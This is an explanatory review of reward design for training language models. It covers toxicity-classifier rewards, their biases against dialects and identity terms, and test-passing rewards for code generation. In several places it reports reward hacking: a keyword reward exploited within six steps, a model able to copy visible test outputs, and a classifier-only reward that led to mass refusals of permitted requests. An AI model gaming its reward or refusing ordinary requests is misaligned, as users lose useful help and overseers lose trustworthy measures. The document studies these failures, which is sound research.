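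DeepSeek's training method samples 16 outputs for each prompt and adjusts each output's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If all 16 are harmless, but eight get a safety score of 0.96 and eight get 0.98, their adjusted rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if eight had been vile and eight polite. In principle, a prompt that produces no unsafe replies can therefore still cause a full-sized update based on meaningless differences in score.

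The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier built from a language model by the Chinese developer Qwen. Its input contains written safety rules along with the conversation, and its output is a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category. Offensive language and insults share one category, "unethical acts", with discrimination and misinformation. The other categories include instructions for violence, self-harm, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright.

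The middle verdict, "controversial", exists because safety standards differ. A designer can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The largest version scored 91 out of 100 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on one set of labelled prompts, but 69 and 81 on another, so no fixed threshold would have suited both.

Qwen also used the classifier as a training reward. When the classifier's verdict was the only reward, the model refused requests on a large scale. This is another form of the blandness problem, since a refusal is nearly always safe. A hybrid reward corrected this. The classifier also detects refusals, so designers can penalise needless ones.

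Research systems combine scores in a similar way. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) trains a model to label risky queries and rewrite them safely. The model's reward is the sum of five scores, for format, the correct label, and the safety, usefulness and length of the rewritten query. WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, supplies only the safety score.

Some designers have also replaced simple checks with language-model judges. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a model that labels content and explains the label. A keyword-matching reward rose almost to its maximum within six training steps, which the paper interprets as reward hacking. A judge model gave lower scores that rose more slowly. Six steps are too few to show that the policy couldn't also learn to exploit the judge.

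### Filters after training

A service can also use a classifier after training, while the model is writing. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model produces it, so the service can interrupt a harmful reply partway through without retraining the model. The score can also influence which token the model chooses next. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, add a multiple of the predicted reward to the model's own score for each possible next token. Their version rates all the candidates in one pass instead of one pass per candidate, and it controls toxicity about as well as the slower method.

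If a filter will be in place, the best training reward may no longer be 1 − t. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trains models that run behind a safety filter, and one of its rewards is simply

r = |t − 0.5|.

A harmless reply with t = 0.02 earns 0.48, and so does a blatantly harmful one with t = 0.98, because the filter will block it. A borderline reply with t = 0.5 earns nothing, because the filter is most likely to let harm through or block something useful at that score. Under the paper's theory, the reward should also include a helpfulness score, but the filter's score alone worked best for the intermediate models. This is consistent with Qwen's experience with refusals, because the reward doesn't favour a refusal over an openly harmful answer. The reward does make the model dependent on its filter, because it doesn't discourage the worst replies, and nothing would block them if someone ran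 the model without a filter.

These designs suggest why the toxicity score alone became less central, although none of them tests it directly against its successors. A classifier that detects rude comments would probably give a low score to a polite, fluent recipe for a bomb. This mattered more once people began asking models for instructions instead of having them finish half-sentences from the web. A safety classifier still has to catch insults, among other things, and a separate reward has to make the answer worth reading.

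## What a toxicity score measures and whom it misjudges

Most of the toxicity experiments described so far used Perspective API for rewards, grading or both, so their results depend on what its score measures. Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched the tool in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have since used it to check their models' output and cut harmful training data.

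*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and concludes that the tool was never fit for the central role it came to play. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text. The review is a position paper and relies partly on two studies that its first two authors led, both described below. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also concede that researchers know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than competitors did about theirs.

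### The definition and the labels

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. "That's a bloody stupid plan and I'm in" is rude but would drive nobody away, so annotators could label it toxic even though it doesn't fit the definition. The classifier learned from these labels, so its score also covers comments that the definition excludes.

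The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. The review cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The same remark can repel one reader and engage another, and a score based only on the text can't reflect that difference.

Perspective also has no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. The short continuations in the experiments above mostly stay below that limit. But if a designer sent a chat model's long answers to Perspective in one piece, text after the first paragraph or so would not affect the reward.

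### What a score of 0.7 means

Researchers disagree about whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that readers will find the text toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe the scores as calibrated in this sense, and their human raters called texts toxic more often as the score rose. Hartmann and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalises them against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic.

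The two views can be partly reconciled. Suppose that a score s is exactly right for a balanced dataset, and that a share q of the text to be scored is toxic. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the dataset, Bayes' rule gives

odds of toxicity = s/(1−s) · q/(1−q).

For s = 0.7, the first factor is 2.33. If 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, the second factor is 0.0101, so the odds of toxicity are 0.024 and the probability is about 2%. With the same 1% rate, a score of 0.9 gives a probability of 8%.

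Under the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, rewarding log(1 − t) at β = 1 conditions the reference model on being inoffensive if t is the true probability of toxicity. Using the raw score multiplies the likelihood of a text scored 0.7, relative to one scored 0, by 0.3, whereas using the corrected probability would multiply it by 0.98. The raw score therefore suppresses borderline text far more than conditioning would justify. Quark avoids this error because it uses only the order of the scores, but errors in the order still affect it.

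### Harmless text that scores high

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited Perspective and four other commercial moderation services with about five million queries. Each of their four datasets held equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts. These were Perspective's errors:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Non-hateful texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
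| Civil Comments | Long, explicit | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Some of the flagged texts may be rude without being hateful, in which case Perspective scored them correctly by Jigsaw's definition. It flagged others by mistake. The 2026 review recounts that in Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because it named an identity. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to reduce such errors.

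The audit found that the problem persisted across the industry. When the auditors swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences, those with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than those with the word for the majority group. Perspective did better than the other services, with coders attributing 6% of its sampled false positives to neutral statements that merely named a group, compared with 15% to 27% for the others.

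Even a modest error of this kind can have a large effect when the score is used as a reward. Suppose that a model mentions gay people in 2% of its continuations, all harmless, and that these continuations have a toxicity score of 0.30 while other harmless text has a score of 0.05. With a reward of 1 − t and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such a mention by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. The mentions fall from one continuation in 50 to about one in 600. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats, so the KL penalty does almost nothing to prevent this drop.

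Dialect causes a similar error. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective was more likely to classify tweets as toxic if they were in African-American English than if they were in white-aligned English, the variety that white Americans more often use. When they prompted a model with tweets in African-American English, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of prompts, compared with 59% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples of each kind, and their averages aren't directly comparable with Perspective's percentages, but the results suggest that part of the gap comes from how Perspective scores text. A policy trained on that score could raise its reward by replying to speakers of the dialect in a different variety of English.

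The meaning of reclaimed slurs and counterspeech (replies that challenge hate) depends on context that Perspective never receives. For example, the counterspeech "Calling refugees vermin is vile" contains the insult it condemns. In Hartmann and colleagues' sample, slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false positives and counterspeech for 9%. Used as a reward, such a score would favour a vague pleasantry over a direct rebuttal, because the rebuttal has to mention the abuse.

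The errors also vary by language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compared scores for Twitter conversations and randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries, and found that German texts scored consistently higher than texts in other languages, whatever their content. Scores can also be too low. The review by Hartmann and colleagues cites an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Training against these scores would penalise a model for writing ordinary German but barely penalise it for using the Hindi insult.

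### Hostile text that scores low

One ToxiGen sentence claims a direct correlation between the melanin in people's skin and their worth, without using a slur, an insult or the name of a group. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts, but this figure depends on the threshold the auditors chose. Given a random hateful text and a random non-hateful one from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher 83% of the time. Training uses the score itself rather than a threshold, so a policy would still lose some reward for veiled hate, though often very little.

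A small toxicity penalty may not be enough to reduce polite prejudice. Suppose the reference model continues a hostile prompt with an insult 50% of the time, polite prejudice 30% of the time and a harmless reply 20% of the time, and these continuations have toxicity scores of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy hardly ever writes the insult, but polite prejudice rises from 30% to 48% of continuations. The average toxicity score falls from 0.49 to 0.07, so the training looks very successful by that measure even though polite prejudice has become more common.

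### What detoxified models lose

Two studies from 2021 measured changes in how well language models handle text by and about minority groups. Neither used reinforcement learning, but both relied on toxicity classifiers or the data used to train them.

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages, then trained others on the same data after removing every page with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest limit left 22% of the pages. They also tested PPLM, which steers a model's activations, and an output filter that drew up to four samples to find one that a separate classifier rated as safe. Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, so the improvement was at least partly real.

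The loss, meaning the average negative log probability a model gives to each token of existing text, increased. After the strictest data filter, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. The loss increased more for text about or by some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering hurt its predictions about actresses more. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English started with a much higher loss than white-aligned tweets, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

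In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, an output filter, and GeDi, which steers each token with a second, smaller model. The toxicity labels came from Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset, not from Perspective's scores. They measured the detoxified models' perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was already about three times as high as on white-aligned English, and this ratio grew to about 400 as the team increased GeDi's strength.

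Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with GPT-2's. They judged the output of all four methods less toxic, but the quality of the writing dropped more when the prompt was in African-American English. The detoxified models often changed the subject. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names the group it attacks, so a classifier learns to associate group names with toxicity. Some of the overall decline in quality may have occurred because the methods learned from news-site comments but were tested on tweets.

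Welbl and colleagues also found that the score became less informative as detoxification succeeded. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of Perspective's high scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5.

Part of the reason is that a larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong when toxic text is rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of outputs are toxic, 81% of its flags are right. Once training has cut toxicity to 0.2%, only 14% are right. In reinforcement learning, most of the large penalties would then fall on misjudged text, and further training would mainly teach the policy to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

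The usual checks on a model's quality can also miss these losses. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a document of n tokens rises by at most −(ln ε)/n. So if a filter rejected 19 out of 20 texts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by at most 0.03 nats per token. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

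The two studies support each other, and the mechanism should carry over to reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards low toxicity scores even more directly. But they don't show how large the losses would be, or whether they would be as large in a current model. Faal and colleagues designed their multi-task reward in response to both studies, but as noted earlier, their experiment doesn't show that it removed the bias.

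### Scores that change with the version

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every update. Retraining makes sense because slang changes and known biases need fixing, but users could not request an older version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective. Gehman and colleagues had scored the dataset by September 2020. In the February 2023 rescoring, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues reported a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale, only 5,228 still scored that high.

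The drift also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models as it added them, so their results came from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring the same outputs changed the share of text rated toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity measured for UDDIA, a detoxification method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication.

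Rescoring usually lowered toxicity scores, which favours new methods. If a team scores its own model today and copies an older rival's score from a paper, its model will appear less toxic even if the two are equally toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison on the same date, which requires researchers to publish their models' outputs.

### When one tool supplies both the reward and the grade

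The Quark experiment used Perspective's score both as the training reward and as the main measure of success. This is risky because a benchmark that uses the same score can count the loss of a harmless topic as progress. In the earlier example, training nearly eliminated harmless mentions of gay people, which lowered the output's average toxicity score by 8%, from 0.055 to 0.050, even though none of the text was toxic to begin with.

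Hartmann and colleagues trace this circularity further back. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label datasets, trained classifiers and language models on those labels, then evaluated those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Some developers had also used Perspective to filter the original training text. If it removed harmless writing in a dialect, the final evaluation would not reveal the omission.

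As with early stopping, a second classifier helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Faal and colleagues trained their reward classifier on a Jigsaw dataset, so it may well share Perspective's mistakes about identity terms. Welbl and colleagues exposed such mistakes because they paid people to read the outputs.

### The case for the score

Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and usually responded in about a tenth of a second. At the default limit of one query per second, computing two million rewards would take 23 days, but Jigsaw raised the limit for researchers on request. Welbl and colleagues also found that when they compared whole detoxification methods, average human ratings mostly rose and fell with Perspective's scores. The score was therefore useful for detecting large differences in toxicity, but least reliable for small differences between models whose toxicity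 was already low.

Perspective also compared well with academic models. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from a single day, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They used average precision to measure how well classifiers ranked hateful tweets above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of tweets that are hateful, which was below 2% everywhere. On English tweets, Perspective scored 10.1% and the best open academic model 9.0%. On French tweets, the scores were 37.7% and 16.0%. Perspective was ahead overall in every language except German.

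These scores are low; on older academic datasets, Perspective's average precision for English was 58.9%. But the low scores come from a test of hate speech detection that used Perspective's "identity attack" score, not its toxicity score. Many of the tweets that the best classifiers wrongly ranked near the top were offensive but not hateful, and a toxicity test would count those rankings as correct.

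### The closure and the replacements

Perspective will remain available until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it won't offer direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with Perspective, so researchers won't be able to make the comparisons that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts. Future classifiers can be compared against those scores, but the archive can't provide a reward for text that a policy has yet to write.

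Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, is the closest substitute. A researcher can save a copy and use the same version for years, which avoids drift. But it was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent.

OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories. In the 2025 audit, it separated hateful from non-hateful text better than Perspective on three of the four datasets. On HateXplain, it scored a random hateful text higher than a random non-hateful one 87% of the time, against 70% for Perspective. Perspective led on the fourth dataset, Civil Comments, by 97% to 87%, perhaps because its training data had similar labels. However, OpenAI can change the model behind the service without changing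 its name, so the service could drift as Perspective did.

Language models used as judges can take a written definition and the surrounding conversation as input, which addresses two of Perspective's weaknesses. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open safety classifiers, work this way. The designer must choose the definition, and editing the prompt changes what the judge measures, just as retraining does. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to disclose the prompts and settings of any such judge.

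There is little evidence here on how accurate these judges are. In the HateDay test, the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B scored only 4.6% and 3.5% on English tweets, well below Perspective. Both date from 2024, and the team chose small models to save computation, so the result is weak evidence about larger or newer ones. A large judge would require far more computation per score, so it is better suited to a separate evaluation than to supplying the millions of rewards for a training run.

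## Code: passing tests as the reward

When a model learns to write code, automatic tests can replace the classifier. A toxicity classifier predicts from a text's wording how people would label it. A test instead checks what a program does, but only on the inputs included in the test.

### One training step

Suppose that the task is to return the second-largest value in a list that contains at least two different numbers. The policy samples five programs:

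- A removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second value from the end.
- B does the same but keeps the duplicates.
- C always returns 2.
- D refers to an undefined variable.
- E lacks a closing bracket.

The training system runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents harm from endless loops or commands to delete files. There are four tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [4, 9, 6, 1] should give 6, [8, −5] should give −5, and [5, 5, 4] should give 4. Program A passes all four. B fails only the last test, where it returns 5. C passes only the first, D crashes, and E never starts. The system converts these results into five rewards, then updates the model to make programs with above-average rewards more likely.

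A and B differ by one short operation, so a classifier that read only their text could easily score them alike. *CodeRL* (2022), which describes an early system for training on test results, cites evidence that a program's overlap with a reference solution has very little to do with whether it works. An overlap score like BLEU would therefore be a poor reward for code.

Running the programs is slow. The system behind *DeepSeek-R1* avoids much of the delay by testing finished programs while the model is still generating others.

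### From test results to a number

The simplest reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It matches the goal as closely as the tests do, but on a hard problem every sample may get 0. An alternative is the fraction of tests passed.

*CodeRL* grades programs by how far they get:

- −1.0 if the program doesn't compile
- −0.6 if it crashes when run
- −0.3 if it runs but fails any test
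- +1.0 if it passes every test

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, keep these values but add a reward that rises with the number of tests passed:

r = −0.3 + 1.3 · N_pass / (N_pass + N_fail).

The five programs would receive these rewards:

| Program | All-or-nothing | Fraction passed | CodeRL | RLTF's added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1.00 | +1.0 | +1.000 |
| B: keeps duplicates | 0 | 0.75 | −0.3 | +0.675 |
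| C: always returns 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.3 | +0.025 |
| D: crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.300 |
| E: doesn't compile | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.300 |

Graded rewards help a weak model because it can learn to write programs that run before it can write correct ones. But they can rank programs badly. C ignores the problem and still gets a higher reward than D, which may be one typo away from correct. If a problem has yes/no answers and nine of its ten tests expect "no", a program that always prints "no" gets 0.9 when the reward is the fraction of tests passed and 0.87 under the RLTF formula. Partial credit works best when passing more tests means being closer to a solution, which isn't true of a program that always prints the same answer.

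The baseline also affects whether partial credit encourages a wrong program. *CodeRL* takes the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, and subtracts that program's reward from each sample's reward. If the baseline program crashes, a sample that runs but fails a test gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes it more likely. If the baseline program is correct, the same sample gets −1.3. Without a baseline, almost every sample from a weak model would get a negative reward.

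CodeRL also trains a critic, a smaller network that predicts the test outcome from the problem and the program. For each token of a sampled program, the critic estimates the probability of the outcome that occurred, and CodeRL multiplies the token's update by this estimate. This weighting is meant to avoid penalizing every token equally when one stray space breaks a Python program.

The experiments used APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, half of them for testing. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes every test. With a 770-million-parameter model, the full design raised pass@1 from 2.00% before reinforcement learning to 2.20%. Removing the critic lowered the final score to 1.62%, and removing the baseline lowered it to 1.36%. The system's main result of 2.69% also includes a step that repairs programs after generation,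 and that step accounts for most of the improvement over the starting model.

### Penalties on the faulty line

Python's error messages usually name a line. Liu and colleagues use this to penalise only the tokens on that line, for example when the program divides by zero or uses an undefined name. If a program runs out of time, they penalise all its tokens, because the fault may lie in the whole approach. They apply no such penalty for bad indentation, since its cause is hard to locate.

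Each penalised token receives −0.3 multiplied by the length of the program divided by the length of the penalised part. If a 200-token program fails on a 10-token line, each token on that line gets −0.3 × 20 = −6, so the total is the same as if all 200 tokens had received −0.3. This targets the update well when the line reported in the error contains the mistake. But if line 2 builds a list that is too short and line 9 reads past its end, Python reports line 9, and the penalty falls on code that may be correct.

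They also generated new programs throughout training, whereas CodeRL learned from samples collected beforehand. On APPS, adding each reward in turn had these effects:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 1.30% | 4.68% | 17.80% |
| + graded outcome | 1.37% | 4.92% | 18.31% |
| + penalty on the faulty line | 1.41% | 5.10% | 19.32% |
| + fraction of tests passed | 1.45% | 5.21% | 19.92% |

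Every addition helped on every measure, but the total gain in pass@1 equals only seven or eight of the 5,000 test problems. Sampling settings made a larger difference. When Liu and colleagues tested the released CodeRL model with their own settings, its pass@1 was 1.30%, compared with the 2.20% its developers had measured.

They also counted the outcomes for a larger model before and after training. Crashes and syntax errors became less common, while correct programs and programs that ran but gave wrong answers both became more common. Evidently, some of the programs that no longer crashed gave wrong answers instead. Training improved the model's ability to write valid Python more than its ability to solve the problem.

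### Test output over several turns

Programmers rarely expect their first attempt to work. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama models to use test results in the same way. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on a few public tests. If any fail, the system adds the error messages and wrong results to the conversation, and the model tries again, up to three attempts in all. Private tests, whose results the model never receives, then help to decide the reward:

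- +1 if the final program passes all public and private tests
- −1 if it fails any of them
- −0.2 for any response without valid code

The reward is still pointwise, with the whole conversation as the output. Some tests need to stay private because the feedback reveals the expected results. If every test were public, a model could copy those results into its next program and earn the reward without solving the problem.

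The training set had about 12,700 competition problems, and the test set had 165. The table gives the share of test problems solved. When the model can write up to 100 programs for a problem, the problem counts as solved if any of ten selected programs is correct.

| Model | Programs allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 10.5% | 16.0% |
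| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 100 | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 100 | 50.3% | 54.5% |

These gains are far larger than those of CodeRL and RLTF, and most of them came from better use of feedback. Before training, feedback hardly helped the larger model, which solved 26.2% of problems with three independent attempts and 27.4% with feedback between attempts. After training, it solved 30.3% without feedback and 40.1% with it. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. This is good evidence that the models had learned to use the error messages and weren't just varying their guesses more.

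### Learning from a group of programs

PPO's critic, which RLEF needed, is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes rewards harder to predict, because the model may later revise what it wrote at the start. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic. It is the method that DeepSeek also used for safety training, which adjusts each reward by its group's average and standard deviation:

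Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The number Aᵢ, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update for output i. Suppose that 2 of 8 programs pass and the reward is all-or-nothing. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, with division by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. For other numbers of passes, the advantages are:

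| Passes out of 8 | Each passing program | Each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If every program passes or every program fails, each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the tests on that problem, even though the system generated and ran eight programs.

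So problems have to match the model's ability. If each program passes with probability p, a group of G programs contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 programs per problem, the chance of a mixed group is 97% at a pass rate of 20%, 56% at 5%, 15% at 1%, and under 2% at 0.1%. Easy problems are just as wasteful, since the chance is also only 15% at a pass rate of 99%. Larger groups help with hard problems but require much more computation, and at a pass rate of 1%, even 64 programs give a mixed group less than half the time. As the model improves during training, a problem that was too hard at first may become useful and later become too easy.

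Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8.0 with four passes and 5.3 with one. Without the division, the totals would be 4.0 and 1.75. The division therefore raises the weight of the single-pass group from 44% to 66% of the evenly split group's. This helps when a rare pass is a real solution, but the update is just as strong when the program passed by luck or because the tests were faulty.

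Partial credit would produce a signal even when every program fails, but that signal may reinforce incorrect programs. Suppose the five programs for the second-largest value form a group and the reward is the fraction of tests passed. After normalisation, the correct program, A, gets +1.48 and B, which mishandles duplicates, gets +0.86, so training reinforces B as well. Without A in the group, B gets +1.63, more than A received before, because normalisation scores each program relative to the others in its group.

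When every sample in a group fails, another option is to make the problem easier. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives guidance on a few problems that the model almost never solves. Once some samples succeed, ordinary training can reinforce them. Training with this guidance raised pass@256 more consistently than training without it.

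### What DeepSeek-R1 gained

DeepSeek first applied this method to a base model without supervised fine-tuning, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Code counted as correct if it passed predefined tests. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs.

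On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although the reward did not score either change. The outputs also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, since the reward did not penalize either fault. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

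DeepSeek-R1 went through several stages. Comparing them shows where its coding ability came from better than the final score does:

| After this stage | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning examples | 57.5% | 1534 | 6.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 63.5% | 1687 | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a broad set, including software engineering | 64.6% | 1746 | 44.8% |
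| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 65.9% | 2029 | 53.3% |

LiveCodeBench and Codeforces consist of competition problems, and Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several languages. Training against tests and answers improved results on all three, but on Aider the later supervised stage added about as much as the reinforcement learning before it. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the last stage's gains in code marginal, which fits the LiveCodeBench result but hardly the 283-point rise on Codeforces. The last stage combined test rewards with preference rewards, so the table doesn't show their separate effects.

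DeepSeek had to create tests for 7,655 problems it gathered from two competition sites that don't publish theirs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The developers discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept those that exposed known incorrect solutions.

### Whole repositories

Competition programs are short, and their tests usually finish quickly. In a real project, a model has to find the relevant files and edit them without breaking the rest. SWE-bench Verified measures this ability with issues from open-source projects. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 39.6% to 44.6% during the first stage of reinforcement learning and finished at 49.2%. Its training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, but DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long. If testing each output took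 five minutes, a training step with 512 outputs would need about 43 hours of machine time.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers up to December 2025 and describes several responses to the resources that running tests requires. The repository issue-resolving systems SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss still base the reward on tests. SWE-RL instead uses a rule that measures similarity to a reference. This takes far fewer resources but has the same weakness as overlap scores, since a correct fix can look quite different from the reference. R2E-Gym combines tests with verifiers that judge a fix without running it.

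The survey recommends using tests as the main reward wherever they exist and adding other scores with care. Posterior-GRPO, for example, rewards the quality of the model's reasoning only if the program passes. If the two scores were simply added together, a high reasoning score could make up for a broken program.

### New ability or likelier solutions

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned new abilities, or it may just be more likely to produce solutions it could already write. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. If training adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when each gets hundreds of attempts.

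They found the opposite across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Code is a useful check on this result because a lucky guess can produce the right number in mathematics but will almost never pass a full set of tests. The code experiments included a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 problems and DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model.

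A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90%, but it also makes the approach needed for the second rarer, so the success rate there falls to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. A yes/no reward does nothing by itself to prevent this loss of variety.

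DeepSeek's account fits this view fairly well. DeepSeek says that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's outputs, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample. On one family of programming puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100. The original success rate may have been above zero, since 12,800 failures are compatible with an average rate of about one in 4,000. But a model that goes from succeeding so rarely to succeeding reliably has, for practical purposes,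 gained a new ability.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition makes it almost impossible to expand the boundary, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, so they use realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. Whether the boundary appears to expand therefore depends partly on the maximum number of attempts chosen.

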